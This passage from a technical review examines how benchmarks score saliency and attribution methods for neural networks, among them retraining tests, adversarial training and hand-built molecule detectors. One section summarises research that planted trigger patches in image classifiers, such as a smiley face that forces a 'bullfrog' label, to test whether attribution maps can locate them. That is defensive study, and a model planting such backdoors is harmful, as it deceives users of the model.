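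An artificial example by Hooker and colleagues shows the same gap, though they interpret it differently. All 16 of its variables share a noise term, and four also carry the signal that determines the class. Removing the other 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of an existing linear model, but models retrained without them lost no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues conclude that without retraining, the test gives a good score to a completely wrong ranking. But a least-squares model does depend on those 12 variables, because it uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Retraining showed only that a new model can be as accurate without them.

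The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds in two ways, without using a network for either. Accuracy was 62% after removing scattered random pixels, but 5% after removing a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can still recognise a bird from a scattered tenth of the pixels, but not if the rectangle covers the bird.

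Blurring a map makes its highlighted areas more compact but can't add information about the network, since it uses only the map. Yet when Song and colleagues blurred the maps slightly, the accuracy of retrained networks fell in 76 of 81 comparisons, which the test counts as an improvement. Replacing each score with the largest one nearby lowered accuracy in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its results level with those of better-scoring methods. Song and colleagues found the same bias in ROAD, a variant of the test designed to remove some of its distortions.

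They also give an example with two pixels, each black or white at random, where the first pixel determines the class. Suppose a method highlights the first pixel for half of all networks and the second pixel for the other half. After the highlighted pixel is removed, the class can still be determined half the time. A map that highlights the first pixel for every network gets a perfect score but contains no information about the network.

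### Is it the squaring that helps?

The success of SmoothGrad-Squared is weak evidence for squaring slopes before averaging them, as D_j does, because the change from SmoothGrad to SmoothGrad-Squared does three things at once. It removes the signs from the ranking, stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling, and may change the shape of the highlighted area.

Squaring a single map tests only the first of these, and the gain was small. The experiments don't separate the other two. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Song and colleagues measured the roughness of each map by its total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Across methods, roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in retrained accuracy, depending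 on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. An accurate map may well be smooth, since objects are connected regions, so these results don't show that SmoothGrad-Squared is inaccurate. A fairer comparison would blur the competing maps until all were equally smooth.

VarGrad's success is another reason for caution. VarGrad is SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of SmoothGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed was often small, so the two methods produce nearly the same maps and are hardly separate evidence. VarGrad also ignores the constant slopes of a linear model, so its success shows that a method can do very well on this benchmark without measuring dependence.

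The case for squaring in D_j has to rest on the mathematics, not on how maps of photographs perform.

### Planting a cue

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained image classifiers to respond to triggers. For example, pasting a smiley face anywhere into a photograph made a network classify it as a bullfrog. The four pasted triggers worked on 92% to 98% of the images they were meant for. The researchers then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images containing triggers, on two networks, and measured the correlation between each attribution map and the position of the pasted trigger.

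Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, consistently beat an edge detector. Plain saliency maps beat it modestly on average, but Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did not. The test conditions were favourable because the images already contained the trigger. An engineer without such an image can't find the trigger with any of these methods.

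The position of the patch may not exactly match the pixels the network relies on. Each patch covered about 8% of the image. If a network recognised the patch from just one quarter of it, a map that highlighted exactly that quarter would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the full patch. Two of the four triggers also worked on only one kind of image, such as a green star on a wallet. The network then has to recognise the wallet too, and a map that correctly highlights the wallet will have a lower correlation with the patch.

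*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested gradients on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, placed at random. Networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers, which indicates that they relied on the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

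A simplified version with ten variables shows why. In each example, one of the first five variables is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. The function x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 classifies every example correctly, but its slope is 1 in all five variables, whichever one carries the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can end up with the same pattern, with equal slopes in every variable where the signal can appear and zero slopes in the rest.

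They count this as a failure, which it is for someone asking what decided the output for a particular image. But the function depends on all five variables and no others, so the gradient is right about dependence. Gradient times input would single out the variable with the signal in this example, because the other four are 0.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, removed the false highlights in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. The simplified example helps explain how. Suppose an adversary can shift each variable by up to 0.35. If x_1 = 1, lowering all five variables changes the sum to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which makes the classification wrong. A function that counts only the part of each variable beyond ±0.35 still classifies correctly, because the same attack leaves 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. This function has slope 1 in the variable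 with the signal and slope 0 in the other four.

The map is cleaner because the function itself has changed. It still depends on all five variables, despite the zeros in its map.

Shah and colleagues trained some networks on only the top-ranked pixels of real images and others on only the bottom-ranked ones. For ordinary classifiers on two datasets, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever they kept fewer than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained classifiers, the top-ranked pixels generally did better. This is another retraining test, so the shape of the selected areas may have affected the results.

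Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured sharpness and faithfulness separately. They measured sharpness with the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels have most of the total score, and faithfulness with the ROAD test, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Map | Sharpness, ordinary → adversarial | Faithfulness, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
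| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette | Gradient | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Integrated Gradients | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The maps became sharper in every case. Faithfulness hardly changed for plain gradients and rose for Integrated Gradients on two of the three datasets. Those gains are hard to interpret because the scores come from different networks, and a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels scores higher even if its maps are no better.

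The maps also changed less than before when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, but they changed more relative to the change in the network's class scores. This may be partly because adversarial training is meant to keep the class scores steady, and dividing by a smaller change in scores gives a larger ratio. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal activations during adversarial training reduced this relative instability in all six comparisons.

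Sharper maps affect how much people trust a network. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average trust in the network's classification was 2.0 for networks with ordinary training and 3.1 for those with adversarial training. Yet the adversarially trained networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from the study's two datasets.

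### Building the network by hand

Researchers who plant a cue still have to infer what the network learned. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this by setting every weight themselves. They built 14 networks, each of which detects one motif in a molecule, such as a carbon atom with one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen. Each layer passes numbers between bonded atoms, and the last atom to complete the pattern becomes active. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules.

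Each network has two versions with different final steps, or readouts. For each atom, p is the product of its final activations, and it is positive only if that atom completes the motif. One readout takes the largest p in the molecule. The other caps the output at 1, so with a single active atom it equals 1 − max(0, 1 − p). The table gives the average probability that an atom in the motif scores higher than an atom outside it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

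| Method | Largest value | Capped value |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Saturation explains why the gradient fails on the capped readout but Integrated Gradients does not. When the motif is present, p is at least 1, and the output is flat in that range.

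With the other readout, the slopes are informative but nonzero for only one copy of the motif. If a molecule contains two copies, half of the motif's atoms score zero, like the atoms outside it, and the probability in the table falls to 0.75. The answer key includes both copies, which is reasonable for someone who wants to see every occurrence, although removing either copy alone would leave the motif present.

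Integrated Gradients sometimes assigned importance to atoms outside the motif. With the capped readout, this made the ranking wrong in about 15% of molecules for one motif. For another motif, it made the ranking wrong in only two molecules. In one of them, a carbon atom in a ring scored higher than part of the motif.

A function of two yes-or-no inputs can reproduce the mechanism. Let f(x_1, x_2) = min(1, x_1(1 + x_2)). When each input is 0 or 1, the output always equals x_1, so changing x_2 has no effect. But on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the increase in x_2 makes the output reach 1 at 0.62 of the way instead of at the end. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 0.19 to x_2 and 0.81 to x_1.

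Matuszek and colleagues used this insight to make the error common. They started with a network and motif for which Integrated Gradients had ranked every molecule perfectly, then added layers that pass redundant information between neighbours. The predictions on real molecules stayed the same, but the share of perfect rankings fell to 7.6%. The two networks differ at inputs along the path that aren't real molecules, so this result doesn't violate implementation invariance.

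Nobody knows how often trained networks contain such structures. The 14 motifs also exclude rings, which this kind of network can't generally detect. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods and recommend using it to study individual failures.

### What should a test report?

Anyone designing a test of gradient scores should first state what the scores are meant to measure, because the correct answer depends on it. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the gradients correctly identified which pixels the network depends on but misidentified which ones determined its classification of a given image. A study that plants a cue should report how often the cue changes the output and whether the network needs anything else in the image.

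The scoring details also belong in the report: whether the ranking uses signs, whether the scores are multiplied by the input, the baseline, the noise level, and which output was differentiated. In experiments by Hooker and colleagues, dropping the signs was enough to make the gradient ranking do better than a random one instead of worse.

Scattered random pixels are too weak a control for a smooth map. Stronger controls include a random rectangle, an edge detector, a blurred version of each competing map, and maps from randomised networks. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside the accuracy of retrained networks.

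Uncertainty estimates should include variation in the network under study as well as in the test. Hooker and colleagues trained five new networks for each setting, but took the rankings for each dataset from one stored network. The spread of their results therefore doesn't show how much retraining the original network would change the rankings.

Averages can also hide frequent errors. In the network that Matuszek and colleagues modified to mislead Integrated Gradients, an atom in the motif still outscored one outside it 97% of the time on average. Yet more than 90% of molecules had at least one atom out of order. Researchers should therefore report the share of inputs with a fully correct ranking and show some of the failures.
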